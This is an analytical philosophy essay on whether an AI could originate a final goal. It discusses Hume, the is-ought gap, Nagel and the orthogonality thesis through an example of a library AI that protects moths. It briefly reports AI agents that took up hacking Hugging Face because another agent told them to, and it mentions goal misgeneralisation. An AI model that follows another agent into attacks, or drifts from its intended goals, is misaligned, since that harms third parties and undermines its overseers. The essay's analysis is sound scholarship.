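# Could an AI create a new final goal from scratch? The origin of ends and the claim that all are inherited or arbitrary

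## What would count as a new final goal made from scratch?

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Philosophers also call it a final end, and writers on artificial intelligence usually call it a terminal goal or terminal value. People first asked whether humans can create such a goal rather than receive it, and now ask the same about AI. Engineers build AI systems for a purpose and train them towards it, so one might expect a system's goals to come from its makers, its training or goals it already had. Some philosophers think people are in much the same position, with evolution and upbringing in place of engineers. This view often comes with the stronger claim that every final goal, in any agent, is either inherited or arbitrary. Opponents reply that reasoning, experience or choice can give an agent a final goal that nothing earlier in its life contained.

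People on both sides use "new", "own" and "arbitrary" in several senses, so those words need fixed meanings before the arguments can start.

### Goals, means and utility functions

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. They allow for vague goals and for goals that the agent never puts into words. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes final goals as the ends that an agent values "for their own sakes". An instrumental goal is one that the agent pursues only because it helps to reach another. A rough test is to remove the further goal and see whether the agent still pursues the first. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of driving to the supermarket for chocolate, which people don't usually do if they know the chocolate is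 gone. The word "only" matters because one thing can have both kinds of value, as the University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* points out. For example, a gardener may love gardening and also sell the vegetables.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The classical case for describing agents this way is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents in terms of lotteries. A lottery gives each outcome ω a probability. Suppose that an agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences never run in a circle, that small changes in probability never abruptly reverse a preference, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. Then there is a function u such that the agent ranks lottery L at least as high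 as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

that is, when L has at least as high an expected utility. The function is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

The theorem does not limit what the agent may value, and it does not cover how the agent came to value it. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls a utility function prescriptive when programmers write it into an AI, and descriptive when it summarises preferences that the agent has anyway. If the function is descriptive, the agent's preferences change first, and somebody then has to write down a different function to summarise them.

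### When does a system have a goal at all?

Armstrong informally defines an agent as having goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, we can assume ice cream is one of its goals.

A thermostat passes an easy version of this test, since it brings a room to 20 degrees from 15 or from 18. Levine makes the test harder by connecting the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of the heater. Each drop in temperature then triggers more cooling, and the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat maintains its target temperature only while the machinery around it stays the same. Levine concludes that agency comes in degrees. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) sets a higher standard for agency, requiring a system to adapt its behaviour robustly across a range of general environments to achieve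 coherent goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that a motivation may need to be integrated with an agent's decision processes before the agent can count as having it. A line in an AI's memory that reads "protect moths" but never affects a choice would not be a goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this sort on a language model that had to find its way to a goal square on a grid. The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the starting square with the goal square, and found no statistically significant difference in how well the model did. They also placed a key on some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it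 up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. This is a laboratory version of the supermarket test, and the result is ambiguous. The model could have a faint preference for keys as such, but it could equally have a habit of collecting them, since keys in games are nearly always worth having. Arghal and colleagues treat the key as a distractor.

Behaviour also underdetermines goals more generally, since, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a mouse running towards cheese, which might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. One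 can reject that conclusion, because some attributions predict an agent's behaviour much better than others, and still accept that goals are hard to identify from behaviour. When an agent does something unexpected, an observer can nearly always find a broader description of its old goal that also covers the new behaviour, so it is harder to show that an agent has a new goal than to show that it has a goal at all.

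### The library and the moth

Suppose a library commissions an AI to catalogue its collection. Some months later, a colony of rare moths turns up in the attic, and the AI begins to protect it by lowering the heating there and sending the cleaning machines elsewhere. When a caretaker moves the colony to the cellar, the AI does the same there. By Armstrong's definition, protecting the moths is now one of its goals. This could have happened in at least five ways.

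Protecting the moth may be a means to cataloguing. The law protects the species, and if the colony dies, the authorities may close the building before the catalogue is finished.

A fault or drift in training may be responsible for such a goal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes two much-studied routes to unintended goals: reward misspecification, a mismatch between what designers intend and what training optimises, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues something other than the training reward while staying competent on the kind of cases it trained on. Suppose that most of the library AI's training examples came from an insect collection, where good records and undamaged moths went together. Training could leave the system valuing undamaged moths, and nobody would notice until it encountered some.

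The AI may also have reinterpreted its original goal. Its instructions were to keep a complete record of the texts in the building. After reading some genetics, it may have come to regard a genome as a text and the moths as the only copies of that text.

Alternatively, the AI may already have held a standard that favours moths. Training on the work of curators could have left it with a general rule that rare and irreplaceable things deserve protection, which it had so far applied only to books. It would then value the moth as another thing of that kind, not as a means to something else.

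Finally, the new goal may not come from any earlier goal. In this case, the AI comes across the moth, studies it and starts to protect it for its own sake, and no law, training accident, rereading of instructions or older standard explains the change.

A simple calculation distinguishes an AI that protects the moth as a means from one that values it. Let c be the share of the catalogue that the AI completes, and let m be 1 if the moth survives and 0 if it dies. Suppose that protecting the colony takes enough effort to hold c down to 0.95, that the colony dies without protection, and that its death carries an even chance of a closure that would stop the catalogue at 0.6. An AI with the utility function u = c expects 0.95 if it protects the moth and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if it does not, so it protects the moth. If the law is repealed, this AI expects 1 without protecting the moth and still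 only 0.95 with it, so it stops. An AI with u = c + 0.2m would then expect 1.15 if it protects the moth and 1 if it does not, so it continues. While the law is in force, both AIs protect the moth, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the attic.

A new final goal must be final, meaning that the agent would keep pursuing it even if it brought no further benefits. Its content must also be new. The curator's rule fails this requirement, because anyone who knew the rule and knew about the moth could have worked out the rest. Finally, the agent must have originated the goal itself. An AI may value moths for their own sake because its training data was skewed. Its makers may not have foreseen this goal, but the AI didn't originate it.

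| How the AI came to protect the moth | Is the goal final? | Is its content new? | Did the AI originate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a means to cataloguing | No | No: the old goal and the law together imply it | Yes, by planning |
| Through a fault or drift | Yes | Yes | No |
| By reinterpreting the original goal | Yes | Disputable: perhaps the old goal already covered it | In part: the reading is its own, the goal is not |
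| By a standard it already held | Yes | No: the standard implies it | In part: it applied the standard but did not choose it |
| With no earlier goal behind it | Yes | Yes | Only if its own thinking produced the goal |

The last row needs its qualification because a fault can also produce a goal with no earlier goal behind it. If a stray electrical charge flipped a bit in the AI's memory and left it devoted to moths, for example, the case would belong with the faults. Reinterpretation is hard to classify for the reason Rajcic and Søgaard give: whether "texts" covered genomes all along depends on how finely one describes the original goal, and the makers may never have settled that.

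Experts who disagree about whether AI systems have goals of their own often apply different requirements. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent said that a subtask an AI had put on its own checklist to serve a human's larger aim was "still an AI goal". Another blamed the harm that AI does on "human values imprinted into the model" and denied that AI has its own goals. Such a subtask can come from the AI's own planning without being final, while an imprinted value can be final but did not originate with the AI.

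A goal also isn't necessarily made from scratch just because no human supplied it. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Levine, another AI agent had given them that goal. It still came from outside those agents, and they may have pursued it only as a means. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, distinguish an AI's own terminal values from its makers' purpose, and they draw a similar distinction between human values and evolution. Friendship and curiosity helped our ancestors reproduce, and people now value both for their own sake, mostly without thinking about reproduction. Those ends differ from anything one could call evolution's goal, but no human deliberately created them.

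### Two senses of "from scratch"

In the strict sense, an agent creates a goal from scratch if no earlier goal, and no cause outside the agent's own choice, explains why it adopted the goal. In the modest sense, the agent need only produce the goal through its own thinking, without its makers or its earlier goals having supplied or implied it. A cook can bake a cake from scratch with flour someone else milled. Similarly, the library AI could have created its concern for moths from scratch in the modest sense, even if training gave it its curiosity and its ability to tell one moth from another.

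The strict sense may be impossible by definition. If the AI took up the moths and not the spiders in the same attic because it already liked patterned wings, that liking came either from outside or from an earlier choice that raises the same question. If nothing explains the choice, it starts to look like the flipped bit. People have long disputed whether there is a third possibility. If there is none, the impossibility follows from the definition and applies equally to people and machines, so it isn't a finding about AI in particular.

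The modest sense is hard to apply because what counts as "implied" depends on how broad we take the agent's starting standards to be. A narrow standard such as "protect rare books" leaves a lot of room for new goals, while one as broad as "pursue whatever is worth pursuing" leaves hardly any, because every later goal could be described as an application of it.

Bostrom points out that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal because others will then trust it and make deals with it. That goal would be final, but an older goal explains why the agent adopted it, so it doesn't count as made from scratch in the strict sense. It doesn't count in the modest sense either if the older goal already implied the change.

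### "Inherited" and "arbitrary"

A goal is inherited if the agent has it because of something it did not choose, such as its training, genes or upbringing. It is arbitrary if nothing counts in favour of having it over another goal. The first is a claim about causes and the second is a claim about reasons, so either can be true without the other. A nurse may have got her concern for people in pain entirely from her parents and still have excellent reasons for it. The AI with the flipped bit did not get its devotion to moths from a parent or teacher, but the way the devotion arose gives the AI no reason for it.

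The slogan that all goals are inherited or arbitrary presents two different kinds of claim as alternatives, one about what caused a goal and the other about whether the agent has a reason for it. A goal might be both, and the dispute is about whether it could be neither. The slogan also makes it easy to infer that an agent has no reason for a goal because nothing outside the agent caused it, but that inference needs an argument.

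"Arbitrary" also has a looser use, common in writing on AI. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In defending it, Armstrong writes of agents with "essentially arbitrary goals", meaning any goal at all. Tarsney models agents with randomly generated final goals, where the randomness represents an observer's ignorance of what the agent values. Neither usage implies that an agent lacks reasons for its goal.

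A final goal may still have a justification. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes instrumental values as justified by their consequences and terminal values as justified without appeal to consequences, which leaves room for some other justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* also distinguishes whether an agent has reason to hold an attitude from whether that attitude coheres with her others. The library AI's concern for moths might fit perfectly with everything else it values, even if nothing justifies the whole set.

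Each claim leads to a regress, a series of questions in which each answer raises another. In the regress of origin, we ask what caused the agent to have this goal, then what caused that, and so on. In the regress of justification, we ask what reason supports the goal, then what supports that reason. Answering all the questions in one series would not answer those in the other. For example, a complete history of how the AI came to care about moths would not settle whether moths are worth caring about.

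## Can reason alone tell an agent what to want?

Suppose the library AI learned every fact about the moths in the attic, including how rare they are and what would kill them. Those facts might be enough to give it a goal, or it might first have to care about something. People who think it would first have to care usually cite the Scottish philosopher David Hume. He defended three separate claims, though he is often cited as if he had a single doctrine that reason cannot set ends. An argument for one of the claims may not support the other two.

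### Three claims of Hume's

The is-ought gap is the well-known logical point that statements of fact alone do not entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complains that writers on morality begin with proofs of God or observations about human affairs and then switch, without notice, from "is" to "ought". He asks them to explain how an "ought" can follow from premises that contain no "ought".

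Hume argues separately, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Some reasoning is about abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and a merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay his debts or go to market. Other reasoning is about causes and effects, but learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to someone who is indifferent to both. In each case, reasoning directs an impulse that came from elsewhere. Hume infers that reason cannot resist a desire either, because that would take a contrary impulse, which reason cannot produce. The modern version of this claim, called the Humean theory of motivation, holds that beliefs never move an agent to act without some desire.

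Hume also argues that reason cannot account for final goals, which he calls ultimate ends. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If we ask why he hates pain, he has no further answer. He might instead say that he needs his health for his work, his work for money and money for pleasure, but that series also stops. Hume thinks every such series must stop, since one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another. He concludes that ultimate ends appeal directly to human feeling.

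The exercise example shows that some ends serve no further end, but the man may still have a reason to hate pain. He could answer that pain is bad in itself, as moral realists such as Derek Parfit believe.

One can accept some of these claims without the others. Pigden (1989) notes in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* that the rationalist Ralph Cudworth brought the is-ought gap into British philosophy before Hume, and that Thomas Reid, who thought moral judgements describe facts, readily agreed with Hume about the gap. A rationalist can hold that people grasp basic moral truths directly rather than by deduction, and that grasping one is enough to motivate them. Someone could also accept Hume's view of motivation and still think that certain facts entail duties, even if a cold-hearted person ignores those duties.

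Hume also denies that reason can require some desires and rule out others, which it might do even if every action needs a desire. In his most famous example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He says a desire can be unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief about its object or if the agent chooses means that won't work. Strictly speaking, he adds, the mistake is then in the belief and not in the desire. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, states the general doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational, but our ends can't.

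Piper, in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, objects that some ends seem irrational however efficiently a person pursues them, such as spending one's evenings howling at the moon. A theory that assesses only means cannot explain why. A Humean can reply that howling at the moon seems odd because hardly anyone wants to do it, and that an odd desire isn't a mistake. I doubt the example will persuade anyone who already accepts Hume's remark about the finger, but it shows that accepting the remark means denying that even an end like this is irrational.

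### Testing the gap as logic

The traditional argument for the gap between "is" and "ought" is that the conclusion of a valid inference contains nothing that isn't already in the premises. Pigden's example is someone who reasons that God commands an action, so he ought to do it. The argument needs another premise, that he ought to do whatever God commands, and that premise is moral. Pigden thinks Hume probably had syllogisms in mind. In a valid syllogism, every term in the conclusion also appears in the premises, but modern logic allows some valid arguments where this isn't so.

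In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior, who had earlier defended the is-ought gap, published several counterexamples to it. One starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an either-or statement is true whenever one of its halves is. If this conclusion is a moral statement, Prior has derived one from a plain fact. If it isn't, we can add it to another non-moral premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and derive that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. That is certainly a moral statement, so one of the two arguments derives a moral conclusion from non-moral premises.

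Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility*, puts the dilemma in general form. Let E be an ethical statement and let F be a non-ethical one whose negation, ¬F, is also non-ethical. Writing ∨ for "or" and ⊢ for "entails", we have

F ⊢ E ∨ F

E ∨ F, ¬F ⊢ E.

Putting E ∨ F in a third, "mixed" category doesn't help, because the gap is supposed to block any route into ethics from outside it. Some logicians reject the second inference, but Humberstone has a version that avoids it. This version assumes that the negation of a non-ethical statement is always non-ethical. E ∨ F has to be non-ethical, or the first inference already crosses the gap. Its negation is therefore also non-ethical, and it entails ¬E. To keep the gap, we must then class ¬E as non-ethical, and so ¬¬E too. But ¬¬E entails E, so a non-ethical statement entails an ethical one.

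Pigden answers Prior by replacing "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs". The fact about tea entails just as validly that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, yet nobody thinks this derives a zoological claim from a fact about tea. He shows that if a non-logical word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any word of the same grammatical type and the argument will still be valid. The validity of Prior's first argument therefore doesn't depend on the moral words in its conclusion. His second argument does rely on the moral words in one of its premises, so it starts from a moral premise.

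Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's 2023 book of the same name, admits that this repair covers only non-logical words, so he has to deny that "ought" is a logical word. Gerhard Schurz treats "ought" as a logical word and proves a similar result about whatever falls within its scope. For instance, from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England, we could equally conclude that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be pampered.

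Russell's own method uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be. Each of her models contains a set of worlds, one of which is the actual world, and a subset of "superb" worlds in which nobody violates an obligation. "It ought to be that A" is true in a model exactly when A is true in every superb world. If we change only which worlds count as superb, "Tea-drinking is common in England" keeps its truth value, but the truth value of "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" may change. Russell counts premises as descriptive if no such change affects their truth, and a conclusion as normative if some such change can affect its truth.

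Suppose that some descriptive premises are true in a model, and that changing which worlds are superb would make a proposed conclusion false. The premises stay true after the change, so the changed model has true premises and a false conclusion, and the inference is invalid. The only exceptions are conclusions that no such change could make false while the premises hold. Prior's first conclusion is one of these, since the fact about tea makes it true whichever worlds are superb. His second argument isn't a counterexample because its premises, taken together, aren't descriptive.

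Restall and Russell (2010) offered an earlier treatment of this kind in *Barriers to Consequence*. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, objected that the descriptive sentence "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". If A holds in every world, it holds in the superb ones. Russell's later version can allow this exception, because A would hold in the superb worlds whichever ones they were.

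So the gap remains, with a qualification. Facts alone can entail an "ought" only when it would be true under every standard of what ought to be, so they never select one standard over another. The library AI could not validly infer that it ought to protect moths if it knew only facts about them. It would also need a premise about what matters.

This result is narrower than many people assume. Restall and Russell found the same kind of barrier between particular and universal statements, and between statements about the past and statements about the future. Pigden points out that nobody concludes from the latter that statements about the future can't be true or false, and that the is-ought gap gives no better reason to say so about moral statements. The result is also compatible with the view that goodness is a natural property, just as water is H₂O. Logic alone doesn't establish such an identity,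 so an argument that relies on it has to include it as a premise.

The gap is also about statements, and having a goal isn't the same as accepting a statement. The AI might believe that it ought to protect the moths and do nothing for them, or it might start protecting them for their own sake without concluding that it ought to. So the gap alone cannot show that thinking never gives an agent a new final goal.

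### Searle's promise

John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to cross the gap with an ordinary example instead of a logical device:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle adds that Jones spoke seriously and in normal conditions, and that nothing else overrides the obligation. He thinks the obligation follows from the promise by definition, since to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. He considers a promise, like checkmate, an institutional fact, which exists only because people follow certain rules.

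The standard reply, which R. M. Hare made in the same year, is that this step can mean two things. It may describe what the rules of promising require. An anthropologist who thought promising was a foolish custom could accept that description, but she could conclude only that Jones ought to pay *according to those rules*. Or the step may endorse the rules, in which case it is a normative premise. Duelling codes also obliged an insulted gentleman to issue a challenge, but it didn't follow that he ought to issue one.

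Searle answered that people who use "promise" in its ordinary, committed sense have already accepted the institution. That may be true, but then the "ought" comes from their acceptance, not from the fact that Jones said certain words. In Russell's terms, a record of what Jones said leaves open whether people keep their promises in the superb worlds. I think the standard reply succeeds. Even if it failed, Searle would have shown only that Jones ought to pay, not that Jones would care.

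### Does every action need a desire?

Hume's own argument about motivation depends partly on a claim that few philosophers now accept. He holds that a passion represents nothing, so it cannot conflict with the truth. He writes that his being angry, like his being over five feet tall, does not refer to anything else. But people are usually angry at somebody, and a desire to see Rome is about Rome.

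Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, defends Hume's conclusion without this claim. He relies on a difference in "direction of fit", an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If his list doesn't match the basket, the shopper should change what is in the basket, but the detective should correct his list. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to match the world, whereas desires are like the shopper's because the world is supposed to match them.

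Smith explains the metaphor by what each state tends to do. When an agent sees that the moths are in danger, a belief that they are safe tends to disappear, while a desire that they be safe tends to persist and disposes the agent to make them safe. Smith then argues that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, that having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit, and that such a state is a desire. He concludes that anyone who acts for a reason has a desire, along with a belief about how to satisfy it.

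Some opponents of the Humean view say that one state could have both directions of fit. If Anna is convinced that she ought to help an injured stranger, her conviction may both aim at the truth and motivate her to help. J. E. J. Altham called such states "besires". Humeans answer that the belief can remain without the motivation. If Anna were deeply depressed, she might still believe that she ought to help but have no inclination to do so. This is good evidence that belief and motivation are separate in Anna when she is depressed. It is weaker evidence that they are separate when she is well, because her depression might have replaced a besire with an ordinary belief.

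How much Smith's argument proves depends on what we count as a desire. Fehige ties desire to feeling. Roughly, someone desires a state of affairs if picturing it fully and vividly would please her. If desires are feelings of that kind, the Humean theory of motivation is a bold psychological claim. A man who fills in a tax return from duty would be a counterexample to it if he felt no pleasure at the thought of doing it and no displeasure at the thought of leaving it undone. On Smith's account, the man has a desire simply because he has the goal of filling in the form. A machine without feelings could also have desires in Smith's sense, though not in Fehige's.

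Smith's broad definition makes the theory hard to refute but less informative about the origin of goals. His argument shows that a desire is present whenever an agent acts for a reason, but it leaves open whether reasoning produced that desire.

### Desires that come from reasoning

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel distinguishes desires that simply come over us, such as hunger, from motivated desires, which arise from deliberation. Suppose Maria learns that she will move to Lisbon next year and starts to study Portuguese. She now wants to study it, but in Nagel's view we can say so only because her reasons have already motivated her to study it. Her desire is real, but it may be the result of her reasoning rather than its starting point.

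A Humean will say that Maria must already have wanted her future to go well. Nagel doesn't think we have to suppose this, and compares the case with logic. People who infer "q" from "p" and "if p, then q" don't need the rule of inference as an extra premise. If they did, they would need another premise to connect that one to the conclusion, and so on. Similarly, Maria may pass from "I will have a reason to speak Portuguese" to a present motive without a further desire to connect them. Nagel extends the argument to other people. Someone who recognises that another person's pain gives anyone a reason to relieve it may acquire a motive to help, even if she had no sympathy before. Relieving the pain would then be a new final goal that she reached by reasoning.

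The logic comparison shows that not every transition in thought needs a desire. Whether people acquire concern for others in this way is harder to establish, because a Humean can always suggest a hidden desire. That suggestion carries little weight without other evidence of the desire, such as Maria saving money, avoiding risks and doing other things that concern for her future would explain.

Finlay's *Against All Reason* reports that Nagel, Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard have also used means-end reasoning against the Humean. Humeans often accept that we ought to take the means to our ends. This rule applies whatever one desires, so no particular desire can be its source. If its source is reason itself, then reason provides at least one requirement that does not depend on desire, and the Humean needs a principled ground for denying that it provides others.

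Finlay replies that no rule of reason requires people to take the means to their ends. A genuine command of reason would have to be one that people could disobey and could reasonably be expected to obey, and he argues that no version of this rule meets both conditions. Suppose a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it. The simple rule would require him to steal it, which is unreasonable. If the rule also let him give up the end instead, then someone who values world peace, and believes that only slaughtering half the world's population could achieve it, would have to stop valuing peace, which is also unreasonable.

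Hume's view is at least consistent if Finlay is right. Even if he is wrong, the rationalists have established a rule about means, which would not give an end to an agent that has none.

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about Practical Reason*, separates doubts about content (whether reason can guide action beyond the choice of means) from doubts about motivation (whether conclusions of reason can move anyone). Humeans often use the second doubt to support the first, arguing that since reason cannot move us, it can only guide our choice of means. Korsgaard answers that rage, grief or depression sometimes stops people from taking even the obvious means to their ends. We conclude that these people are not being fully rational, not that means-end reasoning isn't reasoning. If reason contained further principles, someone might ignore them in the same way. So a principle's failure to move someone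 doesn't show that it isn't a principle of reason, and a sceptic has to argue against its content directly.

I find this persuasive as a reply to the sceptic, but it doesn't supply any further principles. Korsgaard later tried to find some in the nature of agency.

Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and External Reasons*, is closer to Hume. In his view, someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could lead her to it. He corrects for false beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol. Williams counts loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response among a person's motives. Deliberation includes choosing means, but also working out what would make for an entertaining evening or how to fit several projects into one life. It can also involve imagination, and a person who vividly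 imagines an unfamiliar way of living may come to want it, or lose a desire she had.

Williams thinks a person's motives can change. But he also thinks some people cannot reason from their motives to, say, kindness, and that it would be a mistake to tell such a man that he has a reason to be kind, though we may call him cruel. Korsgaard replies that if pure reason has principles of its own, every rational agent can reach them from whatever motives she starts with, so Williams's condition does not by itself limit what reason can require.

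### What a Humean must deny and what a Humean can allow

A Humean must deny that an agent could derive a final goal from facts alone. If the library AI cared only about its catalogue, and had no tendency to respond to anything else, learning zoology would never lead it to value the moths for their own sake. It might still protect them because the law required it.

Hume allows that reason can excite a passion by showing us that a suitable object for it exists. For example, he wants a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and stops wanting it when somebody convinces him that it doesn't. This new desire comes from an older one for pleasant tastes, so it isn't a new final goal.

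In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume describes taste as a "productive faculty" that adds something to the facts. An architect can describe every part of a pillar without mentioning its beauty, because the beauty depends on how the whole affects someone looking at it. Hume thinks that a person who knows all the facts may then feel a new sentiment, and that taste is also the first source of desire. Someone who had never thought about moths could therefore study them for a month and come to love them. The facts and her constitution would together cause the desire, but the facts would not entail it or show that she had to have it.

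A Humean might deny that her goal is from scratch even in the modest sense, and say that she had always desired beauty and had found another instance of it in moths. That would be a good explanation if she had sought out beautiful things before, or would have given up the moths for something prettier. If neither is true, calling her capacity to respond to moths a "desire for beauty" only renames it. Being able to acquire a goal is different from already having it, just as being able to learn Portuguese is different from knowing it.

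Even a Humean about motivation can give reason a larger role than Hume did. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argues that someone is irrational if she believes she would want something were she fully rational but does not want it. Her belief can then rationally lead her to a new desire, although she still needs that desire to act.

Suppose two people learn the same facts about the moths and think about them equally carefully, but only one comes to care. Hume would say that neither has reasoned badly and that they differ as they might over the beauty of a pillar. Nagel would ask whether the indifferent one had missed a reason. Hume and Nagel could agree about everything that happened in the mind of the person who came to care and still disagree about whether the other person had made a mistake.

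## Does intelligence determine which final goals an agent has?

The person who stays indifferent to the moths may be just as clever as the person who came to love them. The orthogonality thesis denies that becoming intelligent enough would lead an agent to certain final goals. Many people, however, expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to settle on sensible goals, or at least to drop silly ones. If they are right, the library AI would end up with certain final goals once it became intelligent enough, whatever goals its makers had given it.

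### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom argues that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, might want only to count the grains of sand on an island or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like that than one with human values.

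He uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use this skill for any purpose. For example, someone who wants to lose at chess without anyone noticing needs to understand the game about as well as someone who wants to win.

Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong adds the case of an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is. He therefore restricts the thesis to goals that are simple enough to use and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence, which still includes wanting nothing but paperclips.

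### If Hume is wrong about motivation

If the Humean theory of motivation is true, a superintelligence could believe every moral truth and not be motivated to act on any of them, which would support the thesis. Many philosophers reject the Humean theory, but Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if they are right.

An agent's other desires might be strong enough to prevail. Even if believing the moths deserve protection would by itself give the library AI some motive to protect them, the AI would still finish the catalogue if it wanted to do that much more. This defends the claim that an intelligent agent could pursue any course of action, but it doesn't quite defend the claim about goals, because the AI would now have protecting the moths as a second final goal, even if it always put the catalogue first.

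The AI might also be highly intelligent but lack the motivating beliefs. It could predict what moths, caretakers and courts will do without ever forming a view about what deserves protection.

Finally, someone might build a powerful system that has nothing like human beliefs and desires, so a theory about how these interact would not apply to it. Bostrom adds that such a system would support the thesis only if people could direct it towards any goal they liked.

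Bostrom gives a similar reply to the suggestion that there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts. It might then be less than fully rational, like someone who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, but it would still be intelligent in his sense.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, reject Bostrom's definition of intelligence. They hold that a machine isn't really intelligent unless it does what there is good reason to do, however efficiently it pursues its ends. This is partly a dispute about a word. Bostrom chose his definition because he wanted to know what powerful systems would do, and a machine that turns a city into paperclips does the same damage whether or not we call it intelligent.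 But whether a system that cannot assess its own ends can become superhuman at planning is a factual question.

### Armstrong's argument in three steps

Armstrong leaves metaethics aside and asks what kinds of agent could exist. He begins with agents that are possible only in theory. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, whatever earns that reward. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines a being with comparable powers and some goal G. This being tries to design an AI that could run in our world and would achieve G as well as possible. If it succeeds, a highly intelligent real-world agent with goal G is possible. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible has to claim that this being must fail, that a human society would fail even after a million years of trying, and that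 no form of training or evolution could ever produce the agent. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

Armstrong then turns to AI of roughly human ability. If people can build such an AI, he thinks they can give it any goal that some human has had, and human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Engineers could go further by adding random changes, or by building an agent whose only aim is to frustrate another agent's plans. Armstrong also imagines an AI with two parts, like a gunman and his hostage. The first part checks whether the AI is making progress toward G and erases the second if it isn't. The second part's only goal is to survive, so it works as hard as it can toward G.

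By Armstrong's behavioural definition, the whole machine has the goal G. But the part that does the thinking pursues G only as a means, and would stop if the checking part disappeared. Armstrong expects a hostage with a humanlike mind to soon adopt the gunman's goal as its own. That is a guess about psychology, so the example is better evidence that an intelligent system could act on any goal than that it could value any goal for its own sake.

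Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable for superhuman AI. People would have to reach such an AI by some process, perhaps by letting AI systems improve themselves, and that process might not work for every goal. He distinguishes two ways this could happen. Under *incompleteness*, no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. Under *convergence*, every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals.

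It would be surprising if all superintelligences converged on a few goals, because every designer who tried to stop one from drifting away from its intended goal would have to fail, even if they saw the drift coming. Armstrong also asks why these failures should lead to a few particular goals instead of many different ones.

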